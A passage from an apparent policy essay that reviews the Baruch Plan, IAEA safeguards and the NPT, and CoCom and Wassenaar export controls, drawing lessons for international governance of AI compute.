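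Baruch inherited part of this problem from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which also began with raw materials because nobody can rule out secret bomb-making without knowing where the uranium is. Starting there made the controls work, but it also exposed the weaker side first. Gromyko's plan had the reverse fault, since the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

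Inspection was a danger to the Soviet Union whatever the order of the plan's steps. Inspectors' records of where mines and laboratories were would also give the United States a list of targets to attack. Foreigners travelling freely could also threaten Stalin's hold on the country. In 1946 Skobel'tsyn expected that any controlling organisation would in practice be American, a reasonable fear when the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its existence.

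The Soviet Union also had an alternative to joining. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. In December 1945 Groves claimed that an Anglo-American purchasing trust controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output and 65 percent of its thorium. He expected this control, the nearest thing in the 1940s to a chokepoint, to hold the Soviet Union back. But a share of current output was a poor guide to how much ore a determined government could find, and American officials underestimated the Soviet Union's ability to get high-grade ore.

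Groves usually said that a Soviet bomb would take twenty years. Those who disagreed, including Bush and Conant, had trouble making their case because secrecy rules restricted what they could discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe report a rough calculation that Soviet economic output in 1946 was about fourteen times the cost of the entire American bomb project. The Soviet Union could therefore afford a bomb, though the expense was heavy for a country recovering from war.

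The American monopoly was also less frightening than it sounds. The United States had around seven bombs at the end of 1946. In January 1946, military planners who did not know the size of the stockpile had drafted a plan that called for 196 bombs to attack 17 Soviet cities. Truman did not know how few there were either, and he was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947. Meanwhile, the American army was sending its soldiers home. The secretary of state, James Byrnes, had hoped in 1945 that the bomb would help him negotiate with the Soviet Union, and he turned to international control when it did not.

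Baruch did not threaten countries that refused to join. His penalties applied only to countries that signed the agreement and then broke it, and the American government had arranged hardly any other consequences for refusing. The Soviet Union would have missed the promised benefits of peaceful atomic energy, which in 1946 were still mostly hopes. Joining would have meant accepting a heavy burden in return for very little, when the Soviet Union could refuse and have the same weapon as the United States within a few years.

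Opposition inside the United States made a better offer unlikely. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans told pollsters they did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon have it. Reports of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 further reduced support for cooperation. The armed forces wanted to keep the bomb because they no longer had enough troops to defend Europe without it. Groves sat on Acheson's committee and signed the letter recommending the consultants' report, yet he told Congress in January 1946 that without an enforceable ban the country must have "the best, the biggest and the most". Truman needed someone these sceptics trusted, and he chose Baruch, who made the terms harder for Moscow to accept.

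### Whether the offer was serious

Some historians doubt that the American government wanted an agreement. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, argues that Baruch's circle preferred no deal because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. Zaidi and Dafoe think that the administration had given up hope by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda, as the Soviet government did. By contrast, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study published before the second round of strategic arms talks, presents the plan as "an early, serious attempt" at control.

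Much of this disagreement disappears once one asks who was serious and when. The consultants who worked on the report in early 1946 seem to have been sincere, since they planned in detail for the end of their own country's monopoly, which would be odd for propaganda alone. Baruch was much less committed, and Truman lost interest as relations with Moscow got worse. A founder can therefore make a sincere proposal in March and still be negotiating in September without meaning it, and the government receiving the proposal may have no way to tell the difference.

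The Soviet records give some reason to think a more sincere offer would have failed too. Holloway finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so they needed a respectable alternative to Baruch's plan. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

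Gromyko was recalling events long afterwards and defending a policy he had helped to carry out. The reason he gave was that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons. If that is right, the two governments' doubts reinforced each other, and Soviet refusal cannot be separated completely from American half-heartedness. But the date of the Soviet crash programme is better evidence than anyone's memory, and Stalin started it before the United States had made any offer.

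### Using the monopoly to compel agreement

While only the United States had the bomb, several American generals and writers favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting it. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic bombing of its atomic facilities.

The best-known person on this side was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, otherwise known as a pacifist. He reasoned that two nuclear powers would sooner or later fight a war far worse than the last one, and that it could only be prevented before the second power had the bomb. Accounts differ on what he wanted. The historian David Blitz describes a call to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace, while someone who heard Russell speak remembered him arguing for an actual attack. The difference matters because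 nobody dies if a threat works, though a government that makes such a threat must be ready to carry it out.

The United States was probably not ready for war. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, about a quarter of the number in the war plan of January 1946. It also lacked the intelligence needed to choose targets, and the Soviet atomic sites were scattered. The Soviet army had 175 divisions after demobilising and could probably have occupied much of Europe in response. Zaidi and Dafoe expect that a war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, though they admit they have no clear source for their casualty estimates. The American public was tired of war and would have been hard to persuade.

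American officials also felt little urgency. Russell urged action before the lead was gone, but they mostly believed they had many years left, and some even opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Talk of preventive war became more common in Congress in 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. Confidence in the monopoly thus weakened the case for coercion, as it had weakened the case for a generous offer.

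Nobody knows how Stalin would have answered an ultimatum, and Zaidi and Dafoe include successful coercion among the unlikely circumstances that might have produced international control. Even if he had given in, inspectors would have had to work for years in a hostile country that had signed under threat and would have complied only as long as the threat lasted.

### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe judge the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Clearer thinking and better-informed officials would probably not have saved it. They think that would have taken a much larger change, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, rough equality between the two powers, or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

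Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that the idea of international control got as far as it did. A proposal that would normally seem naive can become official policy when a technology is alarming enough, and even people who care mainly about national power may support it, but that support is fickle. They recommend broad coalitions and a central role for technical experts, who were more accurate than Groves about the Soviet bomb but often politically clumsy. They also warn that secrecy gives power to whoever controls the information, and that governments tend to improvise more than they follow a grand strategy.

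Several of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe list between nuclear technology and AI make AI harder to govern. States controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies lead AI development. AI already has great economic value in many fields, and its barriers to entry are lower. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, while the risk of an AI accident may look theoretical until one happens. Additional nuclear weapons become less useful once a country can retaliate after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI, so a country that stops developing it may be giving up a larger advantage.

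They also think the nuclear supply chain was easier to control without disrupting industry, and that outsiders could more easily detect nuclear developments. Compute governance partly addresses this problem, but counting chips would not remove the conflict between transparency and security. An inspector who can tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may also learn about military work or commercial secrets there.

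Other differences from 1946 may help a founder today. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers of the 1940s had more directly opposed interests than today's and knew less about one another. A founder that controls chips can also withhold something other countries already use. Baruch lacked this leverage because the Soviet Union did not rely on the United States for bombs or reactors.

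Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws lessons from the episode for superintelligent AI and concludes that a single powerful authority seems much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. That may be right, but the events of 1946 are weak evidence for it. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single observation and that a large shock could have changed the outcome. Stalin would also probably have rejected a much more modest agreement if it had denied him the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began in 1957 with far weaker powers than the authority Baruch proposed, did not ask the countries that already had bombs to give them up.

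## Nuclear safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty: a regime built over decades

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody is using them to make bombs. Most of this work now comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to get them. The agency is eleven years older than the treaty, and nobody planned the two together. The agency gained some of its main powers only after an embarrassing failure. It is the model behind proposals for an "IAEA for AI", and nuclear safeguards are the obvious example of a regime that grew by steps around a dangerous technology. But the United States and the Soviet Union also pressed much of that regime on other countries.

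### An agency without its fuel bank

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency at the United Nations on 8 December 1953, in the speech that launched his "Atoms for Peace" programme. Governments would give an international bank uranium and other fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The bank would distribute it for peaceful uses, and Eisenhower hoped this would gradually shrink the American and Soviet stockpiles. The Baruch Plan had failed, so he offered a scheme that could begin before countries agreed on worldwide inspection.

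The bank never materialized. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* records pledges of 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 from the United States, 50 from the Soviet Union and 20 from Britain. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960.

But the offer behind the bank survived, and countries could have nuclear technology if they accepted controls on it. The United States had tried secrecy since 1946, and the Soviet Union and Britain had built bombs anyway. Fischer, a former senior official of the agency, thinks the technology was bound to spread and the only choice was whether controls would spread with it. Critics found it absurd to try to make the world safer by exporting an industry that could produce bombs.

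The IAEA opened in 1957. Fischer recalls in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) that at the conference on the agency's founding statute, the Americans got Thailand to propose a clause letting any country invite inspectors into its own plants. He and most of his colleagues thought this was naive, because they believed no government in its right mind would ask for inspectors. The agency now carries out its NPT inspections under that clause.

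### The first inspections and the Soviet change of mind

"Safeguards" are the records and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The United States weakened them before they had started by signing a 1958 agreement that let Euratom, the nuclear community of six western European countries, inspect itself. Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, protested to Eisenhower by telegram, but the president cared more about binding West Germany into a united western Europe. The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of western Europe until 1978. Because the Soviet Union could not learn about West Germany's nuclear industry through the agency, it had no reason to help build an inspection system, and it sided with India and other critics.

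The agency's first inspection agreement covered a Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium. Its Board of Governors, the committee of member states that runs the agency, approved the terms in January 1959 after days of argument. The first general safeguards system followed in 1961 and covered only reactors of up to 100 megawatts of heat, mostly research reactors. A government could reject any inspector, got at least a week's notice of a visit and chose the inspector's route. Fischer writes that the idea of foreigners walking around their most advanced plants shocked many governments, and that exempting the nuclear powers made them more suspicious.

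In June 1963 the Soviet delegate startled the Board by supporting safeguards and claiming that his government had always considered them the agency's most important task. Relations with Washington had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union had reason to regret helping China towards a bomb. Fischer thinks the main cause of the shift was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme.

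The effect was quick. In February 1964 the Board set up a working group to rewrite the rules, and a year later it provisionally approved a clearer system for reactors of every size. By 1968 the agency had extended it to fuel factories and to reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel.

The United States then told the countries it supplied to accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. All except Japan objected strongly, because they knew the Americans and feared that the agency might send citizens of a hostile state. They gave way because many of their supply agreements were due for amendment and they still depended on American nuclear supplies. By June 1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states, up from 11 six years earlier.

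### A treaty with two classes of member

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty* explains that the treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states because they had tested weapons before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and the treaty supports their peaceful use of nuclear technology. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

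Governments that would have to open their nuclear plants to inspection wanted their rivals to do the same. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities if West Germany did too. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the superpowers wanted the treaty because each had seen the spread of nuclear weapons disrupt its own alliance, and that they colluded to stop that spread.

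The treaty needed a wider inspection system because the earlier one dealt mostly with particular plants and shipments. A country could submit one reactor to inspection and run another without inspection. In 1971 the IAEA's Board approved "full-scope" safeguards, which cover virtually all the nuclear material in a country that has given up nuclear weapons. In return, the leading industrial countries without nuclear weapons got limits on inspectors' access to each plant. Inspectors would normally visit only agreed points inside a plant, less often than before, and would do only the tasks on a detailed list. Even with these limits, Euratom and the IAEA took six years to negotiate their agreement and bring it into force.

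### How the checks work

A government begins by declaring its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Each plant keeps accounts much as a warehouse does, and inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. They also put seals on containers, so that they can see whether anyone has opened one since their last visit. The central calculation is

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

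Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 5,000 and ships 4,900. It should have 300 left. If inspectors find 285, 15 kilograms are missing. The gap is only 0.3 percent of what the plant received, and measurement errors and residue in the pipes may explain it. But the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. When the agency tested its methods at an American reprocessing plant in 1967, the unexplained share was just under 0.3 percent. Even very accurate accounting can therefore leave doubt about a large plant.

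It also cannot detect an undeclared plant unless material is missing from a declared one. The designers of the 1971 system knew this. They expected intelligence services to discover secret plants and the agency to follow up with special inspections, but the agency hardly ever used them. Fischer complains in the IAEA Bulletin that the agency became obsessed with tiny losses at known plants, when a government that wanted a bomb would more likely build a separate, hidden supply chain.

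If a government will not explain a discrepancy or let inspectors in, the Board of Governors can vote that the government has broken its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but the veto that Baruch objected to still applies, and the five countries that hold it are also the five that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

### Repairs after India and Iraq

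In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. The test did not break the NPT, because India had not signed it. *IAEA and International Safeguards*, a training text, notes that the plants that produced the plutonium were outside IAEA safeguards, although the agency was inspecting other Indian plants.

Seven countries that sold nuclear equipment, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 without waiting for the NPT's members to agree on a remedy. The group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published common conditions for exports in 1978. Its customers had no vote, and it could tighten the rules without amending the treaty. But it had to keep its own members from undercutting one another, and it did not make full-scope safeguards a general condition of sale until 1992.

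By then Iraq had shown that membership of the treaty was not enough either. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme there, even though the IAEA had been regularly inspecting Iraq's declared material. American satellites then revealed two undeclared facilities in North Korea, another member. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which binds only countries that agree to it. These countries give inspectors more information and access to more places, so that they can look for hidden nuclear work as well as check declared material.

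The treaty itself had come up for renewal two years earlier, in 1995, when its initial 25-year term ended, and the members made it permanent. They also agreed on closer reviews of disarmament, a target date for a test ban treaty, and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. In doing so, the countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best leverage, the threat not to renew, for promises that were much harder to enforce.

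### What pressure achieved and what reciprocity achieved

Pressure worked best on countries that needed something from the United States. In the 1960s it got America's reluctant partners to accept IAEA inspectors, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group later applied the same method to a wider range of goods. Pressure worked much less well on states that could build their own plants or felt seriously threatened. Fischer concludes that the security needs of the countries able to build the bomb mattered most in determining who got it, and that neither the early American monopoly nor the later export controls were decisive.

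Other progress came through reciprocity. In 1958 Japan proposed that the IAEA inspect its American-supplied plants, before the agency was able to do so. Several industrial countries accepted full-scope safeguards once they knew that their competitors would face them too. The Soviet Union's shift to supporting inspections in 1963 was not clearly a case of either coercion or reciprocity. Nobody forced Moscow to support them, but it wanted them largely because they might one day restrict West Germany.

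Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why the regime needed both bargains and coercion. The superpowers could coerce some countries into compliance only if most others complied voluntarily, because coercing everyone would have taken too many resources. Bargains left few holdouts, and the superpowers pressured some of those into complying. If this is right, the NPT is poor evidence that rules can grow by steps without dominant powers behind them. It is also poor evidence for simple imposition, because the two dominant powers were enemies who had to agree with each other first, and the United States made substantial concessions to get its own allies to join.

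The countries without nuclear weapons have kept their side of the bargain better than the five recognised nuclear powers. The world still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). These arsenals are far smaller than at the height of the Cold War, but none of the five has disarmed.

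### Members, bombs and years of repair

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the number of parties to the NPT at 191. That number still includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, because the other members never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty has failed to constrain these four countries, which were among those that mattered most to its purpose, and all four have nuclear weapons.

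Still, there are only nine nuclear powers in 2026, whereas President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger, so the gap between his number and the real one overstates the treaty's effect. Coe and Vaynman nevertheless conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies. They base this on their theory, which they tested against data on how the superpowers reacted to countries that failed to join or comply. Such data can show that the superpowers enforced the treaty, but not how many countries would have built a bomb without it.

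Compliance is harder to judge, because inspectors cannot see everything. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and 137 of these had both a full-scope agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states. For most of the others, it had less access or had not finished its evaluation, and many of them have hardly any nuclear material, so the lack of this conclusion does not mean that they were cheating.

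The regime adapted, but slowly.

| Failure | Repair | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom inspects itself (1959) | IAEA inspections in most of western Europe (1978) | 19 |
| India's test (1974) | Suppliers publish common export conditions (1978) | 4 |
| | Suppliers require full-scope safeguards (1992) | 18 |
| Discovery of Iraq's secret programme (1991) | Additional Protocol (1997) | 6 |
| North Korea's withdrawal (2003) | No change to the treaty's exit clause | 23 so far |

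Even these dates understate how long the regime took to build, because a new rule takes time to spread. By the IAEA's count, the Additional Protocol was in force in 138 of the states with full-scope agreements by June 2025, 28 years after the agency adopted it, but Iran was not among them.

The regime survived the 1991 breakup of the Soviet Union, one of its founders. Russia took the Soviet Union's place, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent. In 1997 Fischer was confident enough to discuss the end of nuclear proliferation, and he counted North Korea among the countries that had given up nuclear weapons. He was wrong about North Korea, and his mistake shows that a regime can look most secure shortly before a serious failure.

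### Iran and the 2026 review conference

The founders' change of behaviour has strained the regime more. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. *Text of Rafael Grossi's report* (Tabnak, 2026) describes how Grossi, the agency's director general, agreed with Iran's foreign minister in September on a procedure for resuming inspections, and how Iran declared the agreement void in November.

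A second war began in February 2026. Since then inspectors have visited only the power station at Bushehr. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that before the first attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent needed for a bomb. The agency no longer knows where this uranium is. Grossi's report of 13 November 2026 says the agency cannot rule out Iran making weapons with the material, but it does not accuse Iran of doing so.

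In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 in favour, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* in Al-Ahed News, an outlet sympathetic to Iran. Russia and China had both voted to refer Iran in 2006, and their change of position matters a great deal if Coe and Vaynman are right that enforcement depends on the great powers acting together. In November Russia and China joined Iran in stating that full inspections could resume only after attacks and threats had ended. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no country can suspend its safeguards by itself, as Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports.

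Iranian lawmakers have put forward bills to leave the treaty, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) shows that they were still debating this in mid-November. Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman for parliament's national security committee, argued that membership had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. The United States and Israel would answer that Iran brought the attacks on itself. But the argument points to a weakness in using force against a member. The threat of punishment for leaving keeps a country in a regime only if staying is safer, and Iran was attacked while it was still a member.

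The dispute also dominated the NPT's review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. This was the third failure in a row. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a conference on the Middle East zone, and Russia in 2022 over its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

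Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that the 2026 conference might have failed over something else if it had not failed over Iran. Russia, China and Iran also blocked even a proposal to improve how the reviews work. Yet the five recognised nuclear powers cooperated when their privilege was at stake. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five methodically removed commitments to specific disarmament steps from the draft. The treaty remains in force, and members from all sides still call it essential. The next review is due in 2031.

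### Whether AI allows decades for repair

The dates alone strongly support the view that AI cannot wait for a regime to grow by steps. Suppliers took 18 years to deal fully with the gap that India had used, and no AI model stays at the frontier for nearly that long. The nuclear regime was also lucky that India's test and Iraq's secret programme alarmed governments without destroying a city, which left time to learn from them. A procedure for later improvement would be little help if the first serious failure of an AI regime were an irreversible disaster.

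The opposing view is that a compute regime would regulate hardware, which changes more slowly than the models that run on it. A rival needs years to build an advanced chip industry. An early failure might also be limited, as the nuclear ones were, and improving a weak system that already has inspectors and records is easier than creating a new one. In 1961 the International Atomic Energy Agency had to give a week's notice of inspections and let host governments choose the inspectors' route, but governments could build on that system once the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to safeguards.

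The history of safeguards gives some support to each view. Experts wrote the 1965 system in about a year, so drafting rules did not have to take decades. Governments lost far more time waiting for the great powers to agree, and then for each country to decide whether to accept the result. Those delays had little to do with the pace of nuclear technology, and there is no obvious reason they would be shorter for AI.

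Suppliers may be able to shorten the second delay. In 1997 the Nuclear Suppliers Group discussed making the Additional Protocol a condition of sale. Fischer thought this would put strong pressure on buyers to accept the protocol, though he expected suppliers to hesitate to change the requirements. A reactor can run for decades after its sale, but a data centre needs new chips every few years to stay competitive. A government that controls the chips could therefore attach updated rules to each new generation, as long as its customers couldn't buy elsewhere.

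## CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement: export controls led by one power

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies agreed, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), on technologies that none of them would sell to the Soviet Union and other communist countries. This was meant to keep those countries from buying from one ally what another refused to sell. CoCom is the closest precedent for allied controls on AI chips. It bound only the suppliers, most of whom were already military allies, whereas the Baruch Plan needed Stalin's consent and the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed countries to admit inspectors.

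### How the committee worked

CoCom had no treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted that the founders had ever written down what they agreed in November 1949. Most likely they had a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow whatever rules they adopted unanimously, and no member had a legal duty to obey. The committee started work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. West Germany joined within months and Japan in 1953, and membership eventually reached 17. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of COCOM*, describes a staff of about 20 and weekly consultations in a basement room in an annex of the American embassy.

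CoCom's informality helped keep its members together. German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because other governments, notably the French, would not acknowledge it in public.

The members kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. These "dual-use" goods caused most of the arguments. The lists were secret, but outsiders could work out much of the industrial one because the American government published its own control list and marked the items that it alone controlled. The remaining items were on CoCom's list.

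A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception, and a single member's objection could stop the sale. In 1977 the committee rejected 31 of the 1,087 requests before it, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. A government could overrule the committee by citing its national interest, but governments had done this only about 12 times in 30 years. It was easier to keep an awkward case from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. CoCom could not punish anyone, since each government policed its own companies under its own laws.

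### American aid and the length of the list

The Office of Technology Assessment attributes CoCom's creation to the leverage the United States had over allies that were rebuilding with American money. The Battle Act of 1951 provided for cutting off aid to any country that sold forbidden goods to the communist bloc, but Washington never did so. The act let the president continue aid if stopping it would harm American security, and an exception from CoCom gave him grounds to continue it. According to *Trade as a strategic weapon* (Mastanduno, 1988), in early 1950 some officials in the Commerce and Defense departments suggested coercing reluctant allies, but the State Department successfully opposed this.

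The Office's figures allow a rough test of how much the aid mattered.

| Year | American aid to Western Europe | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe | Items under CoCom embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | $6.3 billion | $1.8 billion | 86 (November) |
| 1951 | $2.9 billion | $1.8 billion | 270 (November) |
| 1952 | $2.4 billion | $1.7 billion | 285 (January) |
| 1954 | $2.9 billion | $2.0 billion | 170 (August) |

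The embargo list did not lengthen and shorten with American aid, as it should have if aid had bought the embargo. Aid more than halved between 1949 and 1951 while the list tripled, then rose by about a fifth between 1952 and 1954 while the list shrank by two-fifths. The Korean War of 1950–53 fits these changes much better, because it made European governments afraid of a Soviet attack and more willing to restrict trade. Four years of data are too few to settle the cause, and the counts are estimates from published national lists and interviews. The Battle Act's threat to cut off aid may also have mattered more than the amount of aid. But that threat was weakening, and in 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East exceeded American aid for the first time.

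Washington's other source of leverage was American technology. Under American law, a French company that wanted to resell a machine it had bought from the United States needed a licence from Washington, just as an American company would. The United States was also the preferred or only supplier of many advanced computers. This leverage outlasted the aid, but it bred suspicion. French officials complained that Washington could hold up a French company's licence while an American competitor won the contract.

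During détente, the easing of East–West tensions in the 1970s, the members approved many more exceptions. The value of these exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation. The United States had the strictest national controls, but it had become the biggest applicant for exceptions, making about half the requests. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, find that as Washington asked for more exceptions, the other members did too.

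### The Siberian gas pipeline

Two disputes over pipelines show how American influence declined. In November 1962 the United States tried to delay an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe by stopping its allies from selling the Soviets the wide steel pipe they needed. It proposed the embargo in NATO because it knew Britain would not agree to it in CoCom. West Germany forced its companies to cancel signed contracts, but Britain ignored the embargo, and Italy and Japan also remained possible suppliers. The pipeline opened about a year late, and the Soviet Union sped up the development of its own pipe industry.

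Twenty years later, West Germany refused as well. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies were making turbines for it from American designs and parts. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American licences. European companies now faced contradictory orders, because the British, French, West German and Italian governments wanted them to honour their contracts. The United States penalised companies that delivered anyway, but Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982 and the pipeline went into service.

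The allies had several reasons to refuse. They wanted the gas and the jobs, and CoCom's rules did not forbid the sales. Reagan had also resumed American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so he was asking European manufacturers to give up Soviet sales when American farmers no longer had to. Lind and Mastanduno describe the dispute as part of a longer disagreement, in which the allies accepted controls meant to hold back the Soviet armed forces but objected when Washington used controls to punish Soviet conduct in Afghanistan or Poland.

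American control of a needed technology was therefore not enough in 1982. Washington could not put pressure on a European turbine manufacturer without confronting the government that the manufacturer had to obey. A founder that tried to govern foreign data centres through the American chips inside them would face a similar problem if the host government considered the rule illegitimate.

### Milling machines for Soviet submarines

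The second test involved a clear breach of CoCom's rules. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold computer-controlled milling machines to the Soviet Union. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make unusually quiet submarine propellers, which NATO had more trouble detecting. American officials traced the propellers to the machines in 1987.

Toshiba had at first turned its Soviet customers away. Lind and Mastanduno report that it reconsidered after learning that French companies were already selling the Soviets similar equipment. The French government argued in its defence that the French machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente had been in fashion at the time of the sales, and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. German and French officials had told the Office of Technology Assessment in the 1970s that commercial rivalry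 would help enforcement, since companies would watch for competitors who broke the rules, but Toshiba responded to its competitors' sales by making its own.

American pressure worked better than it had in the pipeline dispute. Congress restricted imports from Toshiba Machine, and Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports. Japan had accepted the rule that Toshiba broke, whereas the European governments had never agreed to Reagan's pipeline rule. The Toshiba group also stood to lose a large American market. Even so, the punishment came only after the Soviet navy had Toshiba's machines, and smuggled chips are just as hard to recover once delivered.

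Illegal purchases like this one make it hard to tell what CoCom achieved. Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Both estimates came from interested parties, since Mountain was judging his own programme and the department wanted stricter controls. Philip Hanson, in a study that Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded only that the embargo "probably" slowed Soviet military development.

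The weaknesses of the Soviet economy may have done more than CoCom's controls to preserve the West's technological lead. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union got much of the technology it wanted but was bad at using it. Managers had to meet production quotas and had little reason to risk missing them by trying a new process. At one chemical plant, British exporters had to rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it told workers to use both hands, which way to turn it and how many times. CoCom's record would therefore be a poor reason to expect similar results against a country whose companies are good at learning from foreign equipment.

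### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom's members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ended on 31 March 1994. Lipson found conflicting accounts of who started the process. The American delegation to CoCom's successor traced the decision to talks between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, while one journalist reported that Germany had demanded it. The US government had come to think that the embargo was hindering market reforms in Russia and China. Other members wanted to compete for business and felt that the United States had dominated CoCom too much.

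The members had hoped to have a replacement ready, but negotiations took two more years. During this period, which some called "NoCom", they kept applying CoCom's rules at their own discretion. This gives some support to Keohane's argument that habits of cooperation can outlast the conditions that created them, although these habits had to last only a short time.

Russia's membership was the hardest issue. The United States would not admit Russia until Russia gave up contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. European governments refused to start the new regime without Russia, and they and Japan were willing to settle the Iranian sales later. The United States agreed to Russian participation in June 1995. In July 1996, 33 states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement to cover conventional weapons and dual-use technology, but China did not join.

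Wassenaar kept CoCom's practice of drawing up common lists but dropped the power to stop another member's sale. Members exchange information about exports, and Lipson thinks critics underrate the arrangement because members also undertake to deny exports to regions of concern. But each government still decides for itself which sales to allow. The need for consensus, which let a single CoCom member stop the sale of a controlled item, now lets a single Wassenaar member keep a new item off the lists.

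### Russia's veto and the controls outside it

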